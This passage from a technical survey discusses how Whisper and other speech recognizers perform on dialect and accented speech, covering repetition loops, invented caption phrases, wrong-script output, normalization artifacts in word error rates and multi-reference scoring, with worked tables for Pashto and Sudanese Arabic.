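People who want subtitles, meeting minutes or a searchable archive usually want them in the standard language. Dialect speakers often do too, because they learned to read in it. *Saar-Voice* (2026), a paper on a collection of recordings in the Saarbrücken dialect, notes that most dialect speakers read the standard language fluently but aren't very good at reading dialect.

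Standardized transcripts also help software that processes text. *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech* (2025) describes programs that sort German sentences by topic. They scored 54.0 on Standard German text but averaged only 43.7 on written versions in eight Swiss dialects. When researchers gave them Whisper large-v3-turbo transcripts of dialect recordings, the average rose to 52.6, because Whisper's standardization removed most of the gap between dialect and Standard German.

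If the task is to write Swiss German speech in Standard German, the reference transcript should be in Standard German, and a recognizer that writes dialect spellings has failed. But one reference is not enough, because a sentence can have several good Standard German versions. Researchers can write several references or ask people whether the output preserves the meaning.

### The case for the speaker's own words

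Linguists often study the very differences that standardization removes. Whisper's transcripts of Swiss German frequently leave out small words such as *halt*, which affects how a remark is meant to be taken but not its factual content. They also sometimes replace the speaker's past tense. A study of how Swiss German speakers use *halt* would get false results from these transcripts.

A court may need the exact words too. If a recognizer standardizes the African American English "she be working" to "she is working", a witness's statement about a woman's habits becomes a claim about what she was doing at a particular moment. The standard sentence is fluent, so nothing in it would prompt a lawyer to check the recording.

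Speakers may also object to having their speech corrected. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) distinguishes between transcripts for machines and transcripts for people. A voice assistant has to reduce a request to a standard form anyway, but a friend reading a transcribed voicemail doesn't need one, and standardizing the message removes word choices that express who the speaker is. The paper argues that this repeats the marginalization of people who don't speak the mainstream variety.

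Archives have particular reason for caution, because most people may only ever read the transcript of a recording. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (2026) concludes that Whisper is good enough for a first draft of oral-history interviews. However, Whisper had only limited success with Cantonese passages and did worse on Taishanese, a related variety from southern China. If an archive published the drafts unchecked, readers would miss much of what the interviewees said in those languages.

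For these purposes, the reference has to be in dialect, but people spell the same dialect differently. *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026), a set of guidelines for building dialect collections, recommends keeping the original spelling, a standardized version and a record of how one became the other. Some changes can't be undone. For example, if a transcriber writes the Gulf Arabic *chinna* as *kinna*, a later reader can't tell which pronunciation the speaker used.

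Keeping both a dialect transcript and a standard-language version also lets researchers score a model against each, though it takes more work. Blaschke and colleagues' transcriber needed five to eight minutes for each minute of dialect audio. German dialect speakers have expressed interest in recognizers that write the standard, the dialect or both, so neither reference alone covers what they want.

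The transcribers for the Arabic dataset *Casablanca* wrote the dialect words that the actors said. If Whisper gave a correct Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) equivalent, such as *mādhā turīd* for *shū biddak*, the scorer counted both words as wrong. A second reference in MSA would show how many of Whisper's "errors" on Jordanian or Moroccan speech a reader would accept as fair renderings.

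## Repetition, invented phrases and output in the wrong script

A second reference transcript helps when Whisper standardizes a dialect, but some of Whisper's output has nothing to do with the recording. In December 2023, researchers sent Whisper a clip of an interview in English, with the language set to English. Whisper returned Chinese characters, repeating one phrase until the text ended in the Chinese for "thanks for watching". *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports this example, which combines three failures that also occur separately: a loop, a stock phrase from video captions, and output in the wrong language.

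### When the text outweighs the audio

At each step, Whisper's decoder computes the probability of the next token, y, from the audio, X, and the text it has already written, c. Bayes' rule splits this probability into two factors:

P(y | c, X) = P(y | c) × P(X | y, c) / P(X | c)

The first factor is the probability of the token given the text alone. The second measures how much better the audio fits that token than it fits the alternatives on average. Whisper doesn't compute the two separately, but the equation shows how unfamiliar speech can affect its choice of token. If the audio fits every candidate about equally well, the second factor is close to 1 for all of them, and the text alone determines the choice.

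Suppose the text so far makes a common phrase 50 times as probable as the words a speaker actually said. If the audio fits the speaker's words 1,000 times better than the common phrase, those words are 20 times as probable overall. If an unfamiliar accent reduces that 1,000 to 10, the common phrase becomes 5 times as probable as the speaker's words.

The wrong phrase then becomes part of c and influences every later step. Language models tend to give a phrase a higher probability once it has occurred, and the effect grows with each repetition. Normally the audio counteracts this, because the speaker has moved on to other words. If the audio carries too little weight, the phrase repeats. The marker that ends a transcript is also a token, so the loop continues until that marker becomes the most probable choice or the text reaches the software's length limit.

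There is some direct evidence that loops arise where the decoder draws on the audio. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) describes an experiment on 102 Japanese and English clips that tended to make Whisper loop. The researchers altered the components of each of the decoder's 32 layers in turn. The influential components were in cross-attention, the part of each layer that takes in the encoder's output, and altering a single unit in layer 18 suppressed 78.1% of the repetition. The clips were not chosen for dialect, so the experiment does not show that dialect speech triggers loops.

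The turbo model, which has only four decoder layers, loops far more than large-v3. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, made 1,440 clips in which a short unit repeats a known number of times, then divided the number of repeats in the output by the true number. At the 95th percentile, the ratio was 1.0 for large-v3 and 18.3 for turbo. Among the Arabic dialects in Sullivan and colleagues' benchmark, turbo's word error rate (WER) passed 200% on five and reached 368% on the Arabic of northern Iraq, while large-v3's never went above 136%. Removing decoder layers reduces accuracy only slightly on well-supported languages, but it seems to make the model much less stable on unfamiliar speech.

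### How one clip changes the result

In a hypothetical test of 20 clips with 10 words each, the model makes three errors in each of the first 19 clips. On the last clip it loops and writes 200 wrong words, which count as 10 substitutions and 190 insertions.

WER = (19 × 3 + 200) / (20 × 10) = 257 / 200 = 128.5%

Without the looping clip, the WER is 57/190, or 30%. If the software had stopped the loop at 100 words, the overall WER would be 78.5%, although the model would have recognized the same speech. The match error rate, which counts insertions in the denominator, is 65.9% if the errors in the other clips are all substitutions. That is less extreme but still more than double the 30% WER on the other 95% of the clips.

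A WER of 128.5% could also come from a model that fails on every clip. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to publish the spread of error rates across clips, or at least the number of insertions.

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of repetition from a test on 511 Common Voice clips of speakers with Indian accents. Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 19.0%, compared with 13.2% for the medium model and 17.6% for the small one. Large-v3 transcribed one sentence, about an unpopular officer named Boyd, as "the 1st day of the 1st day of the 1st day of". Insertions made up half of its errors. Without insertions, the error rates were 9.4% for large-v3, 11.7% for medium and 14.4% for small, so the largest model was the best at recognizing the words people said.

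To estimate the uncertainty, the team recalculated the WER on 200 random samples of the clips, drawn with repeats allowed. The 95% interval for large-v3 ran from 9.5% to 43.5%. The low results presumably came from samples that missed the looping clips, and the high results from samples that included them several times.

Ginjala and colleagues' original result is weak evidence that Indian accents cause loops, because a small change to the recordings moved the problem to a different group. They describe the failure as specific to certain accents, since large-v3 inserted few words for American and Canadian speakers. But when they inserted a silence lasting 75% of each clip's length, the WER for Indian speakers fell from about 19% to 14.5%, while the WER for speakers from England rose from 7.7% to 30.4%.

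### Phrases from video captions

*Careless Whisper* was the first large outside study of text that Whisper invents, which researchers call hallucination. In April and May 2023, the team ran 13,140 short clips through OpenAI's paid service. The clips came from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The team looked for passages that differed between runs and were longer than what the person had said, then checked them by hand. They found invented text in 1.4% of transcripts.

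About 38% of those transcripts contained something harmful, such as violence, made-up relationships or false claims of authority. After a sentence about Cinderella dancing with the prince, Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" Other transcripts ended with invented web addresses. The method relied on differences between runs, so it would have missed a stock phrase that Whisper added both times. The 1.4% figure is therefore probably too low.

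Whisper invented text in 1.7% of clips from people with aphasia and 1.2% of clips from the comparison group. It also did so more often in clips with a larger share of non-speech. Koenecke and colleagues suggest that other people who pause often, such as non-native speakers, may be affected too, but they didn't test this. In their statistical model, the rate was no higher for African American participants, but the study included only 27 of them. When the team ran the 187 affected clips through Whisper again in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text.

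Whisper seems to have learned these phrases from online videos. Many end with music and a caption thanking the viewer, and a model trained on such pairs will learn to write thanks when nobody is speaking. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran recordings without speech through Whisper and listed the phrases it most often invented. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of these recordings, often repeated acknowledgements or subtitle-style phrases.

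Zolkepli found much higher rates. Large-v3 wrote words for 61.9% of clips of near-silent room noise, 97.0% of music clips and 89.9% of clips of other sounds. Zolkepli turned off Whisper's retries, and the two studies used different sounds, so their figures are not directly comparable.

These experiments don't show that speech in an unfamiliar dialect has the same effect as silence. Stock phrases do turn up in tests of dialect speech. Talafha and colleagues' soap-opera transcripts include the Arabic for "subscribe to the channel", but music or pauses in those clips could have triggered it.

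Ordinary test sets may hide the problem, because their makers usually trim recordings to the speech. Zolkepli searched several collections for clips where Whisper looped or wrote words when a separate detector found no speech. These made up 0.41% of clips from GigaSpeech, a set of podcasts and YouTube videos trimmed to the speech, and 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, a set of untrimmed YouTube audio. Much of AudioSet contains no speech, which explains some of the difference. Still, someone who records a whole family conversation will probably get more invented text than tests on trimmed clips suggest.

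### Pashto without Pashto letters

Pashto is spoken by 60 to 80 million people, mainly in Afghanistan and Pakistan, and written in the Arabic alphabet with extra letters for sounds that Arabic lacks. In *Benchmarking Multilingual Speech Models on Pashto*, Rahman (2026) manually set Whisper's language token to Pashto and tested all seven model sizes on 512 sentences from Fleurs and 13,643 clips from Common Voice, all of them read speech. Rahman measured error rates and, on Fleurs, how often the output was in Pashto script. An output counted as Pashto script only if most of its characters were Arabic-script letters and at least one was specific to Pashto.

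| Model | WER on Fleurs (%) | CER on Fleurs (%) | WER on Common Voice (%) | Output in Pashto script (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny | 297.0 | 337.7 | 274.6 | 0.0 |
| Whisper base | 118.2 | 142.7 | 171.4 | 0.0 |
| Whisper small | 100.6 | 49.3 | 120.4 | 0.0 |
| Whisper medium | 204.6 | 139.5 | 461.2 | 0.0 |
| Whisper large-v2 | 95.7 | 54.2 | 107.2 | 0.0 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 89.8 | 35.1 | 95.4 | 0.8 |
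| Whisper turbo | 91.8 | 40.8 | 110.2 | 0.2 |
| MMS | 43.8 | 16.3 | 62.3 | 95.1 |
| SeamlessM4T v2 | 44.0 | 21.4 | 39.7 | 97.1 |
| Omnilingual, encoder only, 300M | 48.0 | 18.1 | 45.1 | 93.8 |

Six of the seven Whisper sizes have error rates above 100% on Common Voice. The paper's text states that all seven do, but its table lists 95.4% for large-v3.

Medium's word error rate of 461% means it added at least 361 words for every 100 spoken. Rahman attributes this to looping. Medium took nearly five times as long as MMS to process the same audio, which is consistent with it writing far more text. Its output sometimes switched to Dari, Persian or Arabic and repeated a short phrase. Larger models do not reliably avoid these errors. Medium did much worse than small on Pashto, and large-v3 inserted far more words than medium on Indian-accented English.

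On Fleurs, 99.2% of large-v3's outputs were in the Arabic alphabet but had no letter specific to Pashto. Rahman classes this as output in Arabic, Dari or Urdu and argues that a model producing it "has not achieved ASR in any interpretable sense". That is too harsh on large-v3, because the check covers only letters and can't distinguish another language from badly spelled Pashto. In the paper's example, a sentence about not needing a small boat on islands and lakes, large-v3 wrote the word for "islands" with an ordinary *t* instead of the Pashto one and joined it to the preposition before it. The rest of the output also follows the Pashto sounds. Large-v3's WER on this sentence was 100%, but its character error rate (CER) across Fleurs was only 35%, so it got roughly two thirds of the letters right.

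*WAXAL* (2026), a paper on a collection of African speech, reports that large-v3 produced 16.5% of its 2,290 outputs for Malagasy speech in scripts such as Georgian, Arabic or Ethiopic, though Malagasy, the main language of Madagascar, uses the Latin alphabet. Another 76.8% were gibberish or had the wrong content. After fine-tuning, the model wrote Malagasy words but got stuck repeating itself on 86.6% of the clips, and only 14 transcripts had a WER below 30%.

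Dialects usually share an alphabet with their standard language, so a change of script is less likely. The nearest equivalent would be a Moroccan clip that Whisper labels as French and transcribes in French. Scoring can hide this error. Talafha and colleagues removed all Latin letters before scoring, so a transcript entirely in French would have been scored as empty, with every word counted as missing.

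### Does unfamiliar speech cause invented text?

Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, tested whether invented text becomes more common as recordings become less like a familiar test set. They ran 20 models on up to 1,000 clips from each of several English collections, including meetings, court hearings and air traffic control. They then used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to compare each output with its reference transcript and classify whether it was invented.

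They measured how far each collection was from LibriSpeech, the read audiobooks, by comparing the average internal representations of the two in each layer of a neural network:

distance = (1 / L) × Σ ‖average for LibriSpeech in layer l − average for the other collection in layer l‖²

The sum runs over all L layers. The distance had a correlation of 0.91 with the rate of invented text.

Whisper large-v3 invented text in 0.3% of clips from LibriSpeech, 2.5% of clips from GLOBE, a set of English recordings with accents from around the world, and 10.1% of clips from meetings. Whisper tiny invented text in 1.7% of LibriSpeech clips and 50.6% of GLOBE clips. An unfamiliar accent therefore seems to be a much greater risk for a small model, while the type of recording seems to matter more for large-v3. These results are good evidence that models invent more text on unfamiliar audio in general, but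 weaker evidence about accents. None of the collections includes an Arabic or German dialect.

GPT-4o mini also received only the texts, so it had to classify strange sentences as inventions or bad mishearings without the audio. Its labels matched a human judge's 60% of the time, while two human judges agreed with each other 71% of the time. Bad mishearings also become more common on unfamiliar recordings, so they may account for some of the correlation.

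### Whisper's safeguards

Radford and colleagues knew when they released Whisper that it could get stuck repeating text or produce transcripts unrelated to the audio, and they built several checks into the program for long recordings.

The first check compresses the transcript of each 30-second window with gzip. Repeated text compresses well, so if the transcript shrinks by a factor of more than 2.4, the program treats it as a probable loop. The second check averages the log probabilities of the tokens the decoder chose. An average below −1, which corresponds to a typical probability of under 37%, counts as a sign of failure.

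If either check fails, the program decodes the window again at a higher temperature, T, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. If z is the decoder's score for a token, the token's probability is proportional to

exp(z / T)

At temperature 0, the program always picks the highest-scoring token. Each retry raises the temperature by 0.2, up to 1.0, which makes less probable tokens more likely to be chosen and may break the repetition loop. At 0.5 or above, the program stops passing that window's text on to the next one, so a bad transcript is less likely to cause errors in later text.

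Whisper uses a separate rule for silence. Radford and colleagues trained it to predict a special marker for audio without speech, but found that the marker's probability alone was not reliable enough. The program therefore skips a window only if that probability is above 0.6 and the average log probability is below −1.

These rules could work less well for dialects. Unfamiliar speech lowers the average log probability, so the program is more likely to skip a window of real dialect speech if the no-speech marker also scores high. An invented "thanks for watching" can pass both checks, because it doesn't repeat and the decoder may give it a high probability. None of these studies measured how often either error happens with dialect speech.

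There is little published evidence on retries. In Radford and colleagues' results on seven sets of long English recordings, adding retries to beam search left every error rate exactly the same. Loops may have been rare in those recordings once beam search was on, or the figures may contain a copying mistake. *CAST* (2026), which describes a captioning system for television, reports that retries often escape loops that the simplest decoding method can't, but gives no rate. Its loop detector flagged 55 of 9,001 segments, about one per hour of audio.

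Retries may also explain why the invented passages reported in *Careless Whisper* differed between runs. Koenecke and colleagues left the temperature at its default of 0, which should give nearly the same text every time. If OpenAI's service raised the temperature when a check failed, as its published program does, the retries would have introduced random differences between runs.

Researchers often leave the retries off when they test Whisper. Ginjala and colleagues, Zolkepli, and Rahman all took the most probable token at every step, and Rahman did so because retries give different results each time. Rahman also tried beam search on 100 Pashto sentences, and the WER changed by less than 1.5 points. But that test used large-v3, which looped much less than medium, so it doesn't show whether medium would still have a WER of 461% with OpenAI's usual settings.

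Tests without retries still reflect what many users get. Companies often run Whisper on vLLM, a program for serving models to many users at once. Zolkepli points out that vLLM has no setting for the repetition, probability or silence thresholds. A WER above 100% from such a test may therefore be realistic for one product and far too high for another that uses the same model.

Training a model to output nothing when no one is speaking can make it miss real speech. Zolkepli tested a version of turbo that the Malaysian company Mesolitica had fine-tuned partly on audio without speech. It wrote words for only 16.7% of the near-silent clips, but it recovered 41.1% of the phrases people said, compared with 69.8% for the model it was fine-tuned from. Trying to suppress invented text in a dialect transcriber could likewise delete dialect speech.

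### Other designs

Encoder-only models can't loop the way Whisper does, because their output is tied to the sound. On the Indian-accented clips, wav2vec 2.0 inserted 92 words, none of them in loops, while Whisper large-v3 inserted 495. Encoder-only models can still have word error rates above 100%. MMS reached 113.8% on Moroccan Arabic, probably because it split words in two.

Atwany and colleagues report that encoder-only models invent the least text relative to their WER. But one of them, a wav2vec 2.0 model, invented text in 10.3% of the GLOBE clips, four times the rate of large-v3, because it made far more errors of every kind.

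Recognizers built on large language models can also output words that nobody said. One such model, Qwen3-Omni, had a WER of 247% on Tunisian Arabic in Arab Voices but stayed below 100% on every other dialect. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on recognizing whispered speech, reports that another such model, Qwen3-ASR, wrote text for 25.2% of files that contained only noise.

These systems differ widely in how many words they insert and how much they repeat. When Ginjala and colleagues silenced 30% of each clip in a set of American recordings, the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-ASR inserted 1,353 words, with hardly any repetition. The 8-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite-Speech inserted 10,187, about half of them in loops, and large-v3 inserted 10,365.

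Ginjala and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each system compresses the audio before passing it to the language model. Granite compresses it heavily and Qwen3-ASR very little. This fits the idea that loops start when the decoder gets too little information from the audio, but the two systems also differ in their training data, encoders and language models.

A model's training data can matter more than its design. SeamlessM4T has an encoder and a decoder, like Whisper, but it wrote Pashto in Pashto script 97% of the time, with a word error rate of 44.0% on Fleurs and 39.7% on Common Voice.

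## How spelling and scoring choices change the error rate

A repetition loop or an invented caption is clearly a mistake, but a spelling that differs from the reference transcript may not be, because most dialects have no fixed spelling.

In Cairo, "he does not say it" is a single spoken word, roughly *mabiʾulhāsh*. *Unified Guidelines and Resources for Arabic Dialect Orthography* lists 27 spellings of it, found with Google in September 2017. The most common, with about 26,000 results, is *mbyqwlhāsh*. The next, with about 13,000, writes the negative as a separate word, *mā byqwlhāsh*. If a model writes one of these and the reference transcript has the other, the error rate depends on which spelling is in the reference.

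| Reference | Output | WER | CER |
|---|---|---|---|
| *mā byqwlhāsh* | *mbyqwlhāsh* | 2/2 = 100% | 2/11 = 18% |
| *mbyqwlhāsh* | *mā byqwlhāsh* | 2/1 = 200% | 2/9 = 22% |

English and Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) have agreed spellings, so their error rates include a much smaller penalty for spelling differences, such as one vowel letter and a space. This makes the gap between standard and dialect speech look wider than it is.

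### Whisper's two normalizers

Radford and colleagues wrote one program to clean up English text before scoring and a simpler one for all other languages. The English normalizer removes bracketed text and fillers such as "um", expands contractions, writes numbers as digits and changes British spellings to American ones. Suppose the reference is "he is paying sixty-eight million dollars for the theatre" and the model outputs "He's paying $68 million for the theater." Before cleaning, the output has five errors in nine reference words, a WER of 56%. After cleaning, the two texts are identical.

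Cleaning the text before scoring cut the word error rate (WER) by up to half on several datasets, usually because of a quirk in the reference transcripts, such as a space inside every contraction.

OpenAI's team built the English rules by reading Whisper's output for harmless differences that had been counted as errors. They warned that the rules might therefore suit Whisper better than other models, and compared them with a normalizer that Koenecke's team had written independently for its 2020 study of Black and White speakers. The two had similar effects on most datasets. On two collections of telephone calls and a set of read newspaper sentences, OpenAI's rules helped Whisper noticeably more than other models, mainly because of how they handled contractions and sums of money. Those rules are reasonable, since writing "you are" for "you're" is not a mishearing. But they help less with models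 whose output differs in other harmless ways, and none of the rules is designed for dialect.

For other languages, Radford and colleagues wrote that they lacked the linguistic knowledge to do the same. Their basic normalizer removes bracketed text, replaces punctuation and symbols with spaces, and lowercases everything. It leaves numbers alone, so "25" counts as an error when a German reference has *fünfundzwanzig*. *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's multilingual evaluations and the Open ASR Leaderboard still rely on Whisper's normalization.

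### A rule that deletes vowels

The basic normalizer also replaces every "mark" with a space. Marks are a category of characters in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character in the world's scripts. Finnish *ä* survives because the program first combines the letter and its dots into one character. Hindi and many other Indian languages write most vowels as marks attached to a consonant, and Unicode has no single character for these combinations. The normalizer therefore replaces those vowels with spaces, which splits the words.

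The Hindi words *din* ("day") and *dān* ("donation") differ only in a vowel mark. Normalization replaces that mark with a space, so both words become the separate letters *d* and *n*. If a model writes *dān* for *din*, the scorer counts two correct words instead of one error.

In *What is lost in Normalization?*, Manohar, Pillai and Sherly (2024) scored the small Whisper model on Fleurs with and without the basic normalizer, then did the same with versions fine-tuned for each language.

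| Language | Fall in WER, released model (points) | Fall in WER, fine-tuned model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Finnish | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Hindi | 21.9 | 10.7 |
| Tamil | 41.5 | 21.3 |
| Malayalam | 152.2 | 34.1 |

Some of the drop in error rate for the Indian languages is legitimate, because removing punctuation lowers the error rate in any language. The study didn't test a normalizer that keeps the vowels, so its results don't show exactly how much of the drop is spurious, but the English and Finnish results suggest that punctuation accounts for only a few points.

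OpenAI's published figures for these languages have the same problem. Deleted vowels probably explain part of Hindi's lead over Hebrew, which is surprising because Hebrew had far more training speech.

Where a reference includes Arabic short-vowel marks, the basic normalizer replaces them with spaces and so splits words into pieces, while Whisper's output, which usually has no vowel marks, stays whole. This probably explains most of the disagreement between two results on the Arabic part of Common Voice 9. Radford and colleagues report a WER of 53.8% for large-v2, while Talafha's team, who deleted the marks without leaving spaces, got 19.2%. The WER on the Egyptian YouTube videos is 43.5%, so people reading formal Arabic seem harder to transcribe than those videos by the first figure but far easier by the second.

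Scoring can also overstate the error rate for Indian languages. *Towards Orthographically-Informed Evaluation of Speech Recognition Systems for Indian Languages* (2026) reports that WERs for these languages are much higher than the error readers perceive, because many words have several valid spellings.

A careful normalizer for each language would fix much of this, but *Advocating Character Error Rate for Multilingual ASR Evaluation* (2024) notes that writing hundreds of them is hard. It recommends the character error rate (CER), which reduces the penalty for a missing space or an extra vowel letter. However, CER also gives a small penalty to some real mistakes, since *din* and *dān* are different words that differ by only one character.

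### Sudanese Arabic scored three ways

In November 2026, Hamed re-evaluated Whisper on Sudanese Arabic and published the settings, the normalizer and the scoring code. The main test set, OOOK-Eval, has 797 clips (1.81 hours) of broadcast speech. A second set comes from the main open collection of Sudanese speech, which contains about four hours from two television programmes.

Hamed ran five released Whisper models and three that had been fine-tuned on the open collection, always setting the language to Arabic and taking the most probable token at each step. The study scored each transcript as written, after Whisper's basic normalizer, and after an Arabic normalizer that removes vowel marks, merges letters that Arabic writers often interchange, and joins *w* ("and") to the following word.

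| Model | WER as written (%) | WER, basic normalizer (%) | WER, Arabic normalizer (%) | CER, Arabic normalizer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 90.1 | 89.6 | 85.2 | 51.2 |
| Whisper medium | 72.4 | 71.6 | 66.3 | 37.0 |
| Whisper large-v2 | 69.4 | 68.5 | 62.5 | 36.3 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 66.4 | 65.5 | 59.3 | 31.5 |
| Whisper turbo | 70.1 | 69.7 | 63.2 | 34.4 |
| small, fine-tuned in 2022 | 67.4 | 67.4 | 56.5 | 24.6 |
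| small, fine-tuned by Hamed | 75.8 | 75.5 | 65.1 | 33.1 |
| turbo, fine-tuned by Hamed | 71.5 | 71.5 | 58.8 | 27.0 |

Whisper's own normalizer made almost no difference to the word error rate (WER). The Arabic normalizer lowered WER by 10.8 to 12.7 points for the fine-tuned models, about twice as much as for the released models (4.9 to 7.1 points).

The open collection's transcribers write *w* as a separate word, while OOOK-Eval's mostly attach it to the next word. Joining the *w* lowered the fine-tuned models' error rates by 4.9 to 5.9 points and the released models' by less than one point. The fine-tuned models gained more because they had learned the open collection's spelling. Merging the variants of *alif*, the first letter of the Arabic alphabet, lowered every model's error rate by about three points.

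The choice of normalizer changed which model had the lower error rate. On the text as written, Hamed's fine-tuned turbo model had an error rate about five points higher than large-v3's. After Arabic normalization, its error rate was slightly lower than large-v3's, though neither difference was statistically significant. On the second test set, which shares the training data's spelling, normalization changed the fine-tuned models' error rates by only about two points. Joining the *w* raised them slightly on this set because it merged words the models had separated correctly.

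A normalizer of this kind can't catch everything. In one clip from the second set, a speaker says "Who's in the house? It's all rented. We rented out the sitting room." This is large-v3's transcript after the variants of *alif* have been merged.

| Reference | *albyt* | *fyhw* | *mnw* | *klw* | – | *majr* | *alṣalwn* | *ajrnahw* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | *albyt* | *fyh* | *ymnw* | *kl* | *ma* | *ajr* | *alṣalwn* | *ajrnah* |
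| Count | H | S | S | S | I | S | H | S |

The WER is 6/7, or 86%, but the CER is 15%. Two of the six word errors, *fyh* ("in it") and *ajrnah* ("we rented it"), are the MSA spellings of the same words, and a Sudanese reader would probably accept them. The other four are real mistakes. Accepting the two spellings would lower the WER to 57%.

### Loops, speakers and bad copies

The Sudanese figures also differ for reasons other than spelling. Ayman Mansour, who created OOOK-Eval, reported a WER of 78.8% for large-v2 in an earlier 2026 paper, against 69.4% in Hamed's run on the same test set. Hamed reproduced Mansour's figure for the 2022 fine-tuned model almost exactly (67.4% against 67.7%), so the recordings and the scoring probably match. Letting Whisper detect the language added only 0.9 points. Mansour didn't publish the decoding settings, and the rest of the difference is unexplained.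 The fine-tuned model's lead over large-v2 is 11 points in Mansour's paper and 2 in Hamed's, a difference that matters to anyone choosing a model.

Hamed gives a 95% confidence interval for each WER, found by recalculating the WER on 1,000 random redraws of the clips. Ginjala and colleagues used the same method with 200 redraws. The interval for large-v3 is 60.8% to 73.0%, about four times as wide as the interval for the 2022 fine-tuned model, which is 65.9% to 69.0%.

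Large-v3's range is so wide because a few clips account for many of its errors. Eleven of its transcripts (about 1.4%) were loops or stock phrases such as "subscribe to the channel", and they contained 14% of its word errors. The 2022 model produced none. A rule that collapses repeated phrases cut large-v3's WER from 66.4% to 58.0%, but Hamed chose the rule after seeing the transcripts and doesn't count the reduction as a result.

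Hamed compared two models by scoring both on the same random draws and taking the difference each time. Large-v3's WER was one point better than the 2022 model's on average, but the interval ran from 6.6 points better to 5.3 points worse, so the test doesn't show which has the lower WER. The fine-tuned model was clearly better on CER.

The intervals for the second test set are too narrow because it has only five speakers, three of whom said 87% of the words. Resampling clips shows how the results might change with different sentences from those five people, but not with different speakers. The fine-tuned turbo model's WER ranged from 35% to 60% across the five, so another small group of Sudanese speakers could easily give a different average. Hamed advises treating differences of less than about 10 points on this set as unresolved.

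Fine-tuning turbo on three hours of the television speech cut its WER from 83.2% to 43.0% on these five speakers, who were not in the training data. The change on OOOK-Eval was not significant under either scoring method. Other researchers have had mixed results when testing how far such gains generalize.

Hamed found that in a popular public copy of the open collection, only 85 of 3,547 audio clips had the right transcript. Most of the others had the text of a neighbouring clip, probably because a conversion program shifted the order. Even a perfect recognizer would have a very high error rate on this copy, and no normalizer could fix that.

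The other problem was in Hamed's own first version, where 58 of the 369 clips in the second test set had left and right channels that were inverted copies of each other. Averaging the two channels into one cancelled almost all the speech. Fixing this lowered the small model's WER from 136.4% to 92.0% and large-v3's from 83.0% to 76.0%.

Hamed ends with a checklist for testing recognizers on dialects:

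- Report the WER both as written and after a documented normalizer, and publish the normalizer.
- State how the software chose tokens, which language token it used, and any limits on length or repetition.
- Keep the test speakers out of the training data, and use a separate development set to choose between versions of a model.
- Test on a second source of speech.
- Give confidence intervals, paired comparisons and the number of speakers.
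- Include current models without fine-tuning, such as large-v3.
- Report the CER and the number of invented transcripts.
- Use the original data, and check that the audio matches the text.

Most of this takes very little effort. The two tests of large-v2 on Emirati soap operas gave results 39 points apart, which might have been easy to reconcile if both teams had followed the second item.

### Accepting more than one transcript

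Instead of rewriting the text, researchers can accept several spellings, as the MGB organizers did with their four transcripts. Ali, Magdy and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-Reference WER for Evaluating ASR for Languages with No Orthographic Rules*, asked five people to transcribe each clip of Egyptian and North African speech from Al Jazeera. Their program lines up the recognizer's output with each transcript in turn. A word that matches any of them is correct (C). It is an insertion only if no transcriber wrote anything in that position, and a missing word is a deletion only if all five wrote one. The multi-reference WER is

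MR-WER = (S + D + I) / (S + D + C)

Scored against one transcript at a time, their recognizer got more than 70% of the Egyptian words wrong. Each added transcript lowered the figure.

| Transcripts used | Egyptian (%) | North African (%) |
|---|---|---|
| one (average) | 71.4 | 80.2 |
| two | 53.4 | 60.4 |
| three | 46.4 | 52.8 |
| four | 42.3 | 48.7 |
| five | 39.7 | 45.9 |
| five, and two must agree | 50.7 | 56.7 |
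| five, and three must agree | 61.6 | 67.5 |

This method could excuse a real mistake if just one careless transcriber made the same one. In the last two rows, a word therefore counts as correct only if two or three people wrote it. The error rates there are much higher but still below the single-transcript average.

The WER was still falling when the fifth transcript came in, so a score from three transcripts isn't comparable with a score from five.

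These figures probably exaggerate the role of spelling. The team applied no normalization, so every harmless variant of a letter counted as an error. The transcribers also disagreed with each other, with a median WER of 59% when one Egyptian transcript was scored against another. The 2015 paper attributes this to valid variation, but some of it was probably careless work by people recruited online, because a later experiment found much closer agreement. For *WERd* (2017), Ali, Nakov and colleagues had five Egyptians transcribe two hours of broadcasts. Nearly every pair agreed on 71% to 80% of the words before normalization and 83% to 87% after it.

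On the 2017 recordings, after normalization, a recognizer's word error rate averaged 46.0% against single transcripts and 25.3% against all five together. Spelling doesn't explain the whole 21-point drop, because some transcribers wrote names such as "BBC" in Latin letters and others in Arabic letters, and some left out filler words that others kept.

Because five transcripts cost five times as much as one, Ali and colleagues looked for spelling variants in half a billion Arabic tweets. If two similar-looking words or phrases often appeared between the same neighbouring words, their program stored them as a pair, and the scorer then accepted either one. The program collected 11 million pairs. At the loosest setting, 8% of the matches in the test were wrong.

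The paper compares the resulting 34.3% error rate with an ordinary WER of 46.2% on the same transcript. Most of that difference comes from the new scoring program, which gave 37.4% without any of the pairs. The spelling variants lowered the rate by only about three points, so the comparison overstates their effect.

Newer tools make it easier to score output against several acceptable transcripts. *asr_eval* (Sedukhin and Kostin, 2026) describes one such tool and relabels popular Russian test sets with more than one valid transcription. *NADI 2026* (Sullivan, Talafha and colleagues, 2026) reports on an Arabic speech processing competition that still scored each output against one transcript. On Tunisian speech mixed with French and English, merging the variants of one letter lowered the top five teams' WERs by about 0.3 points and left their order unchanged. The organizers call this a lower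 bound on the effect of spelling and suggest multi-reference scoring for future editions.

### Giving a dialect one spelling

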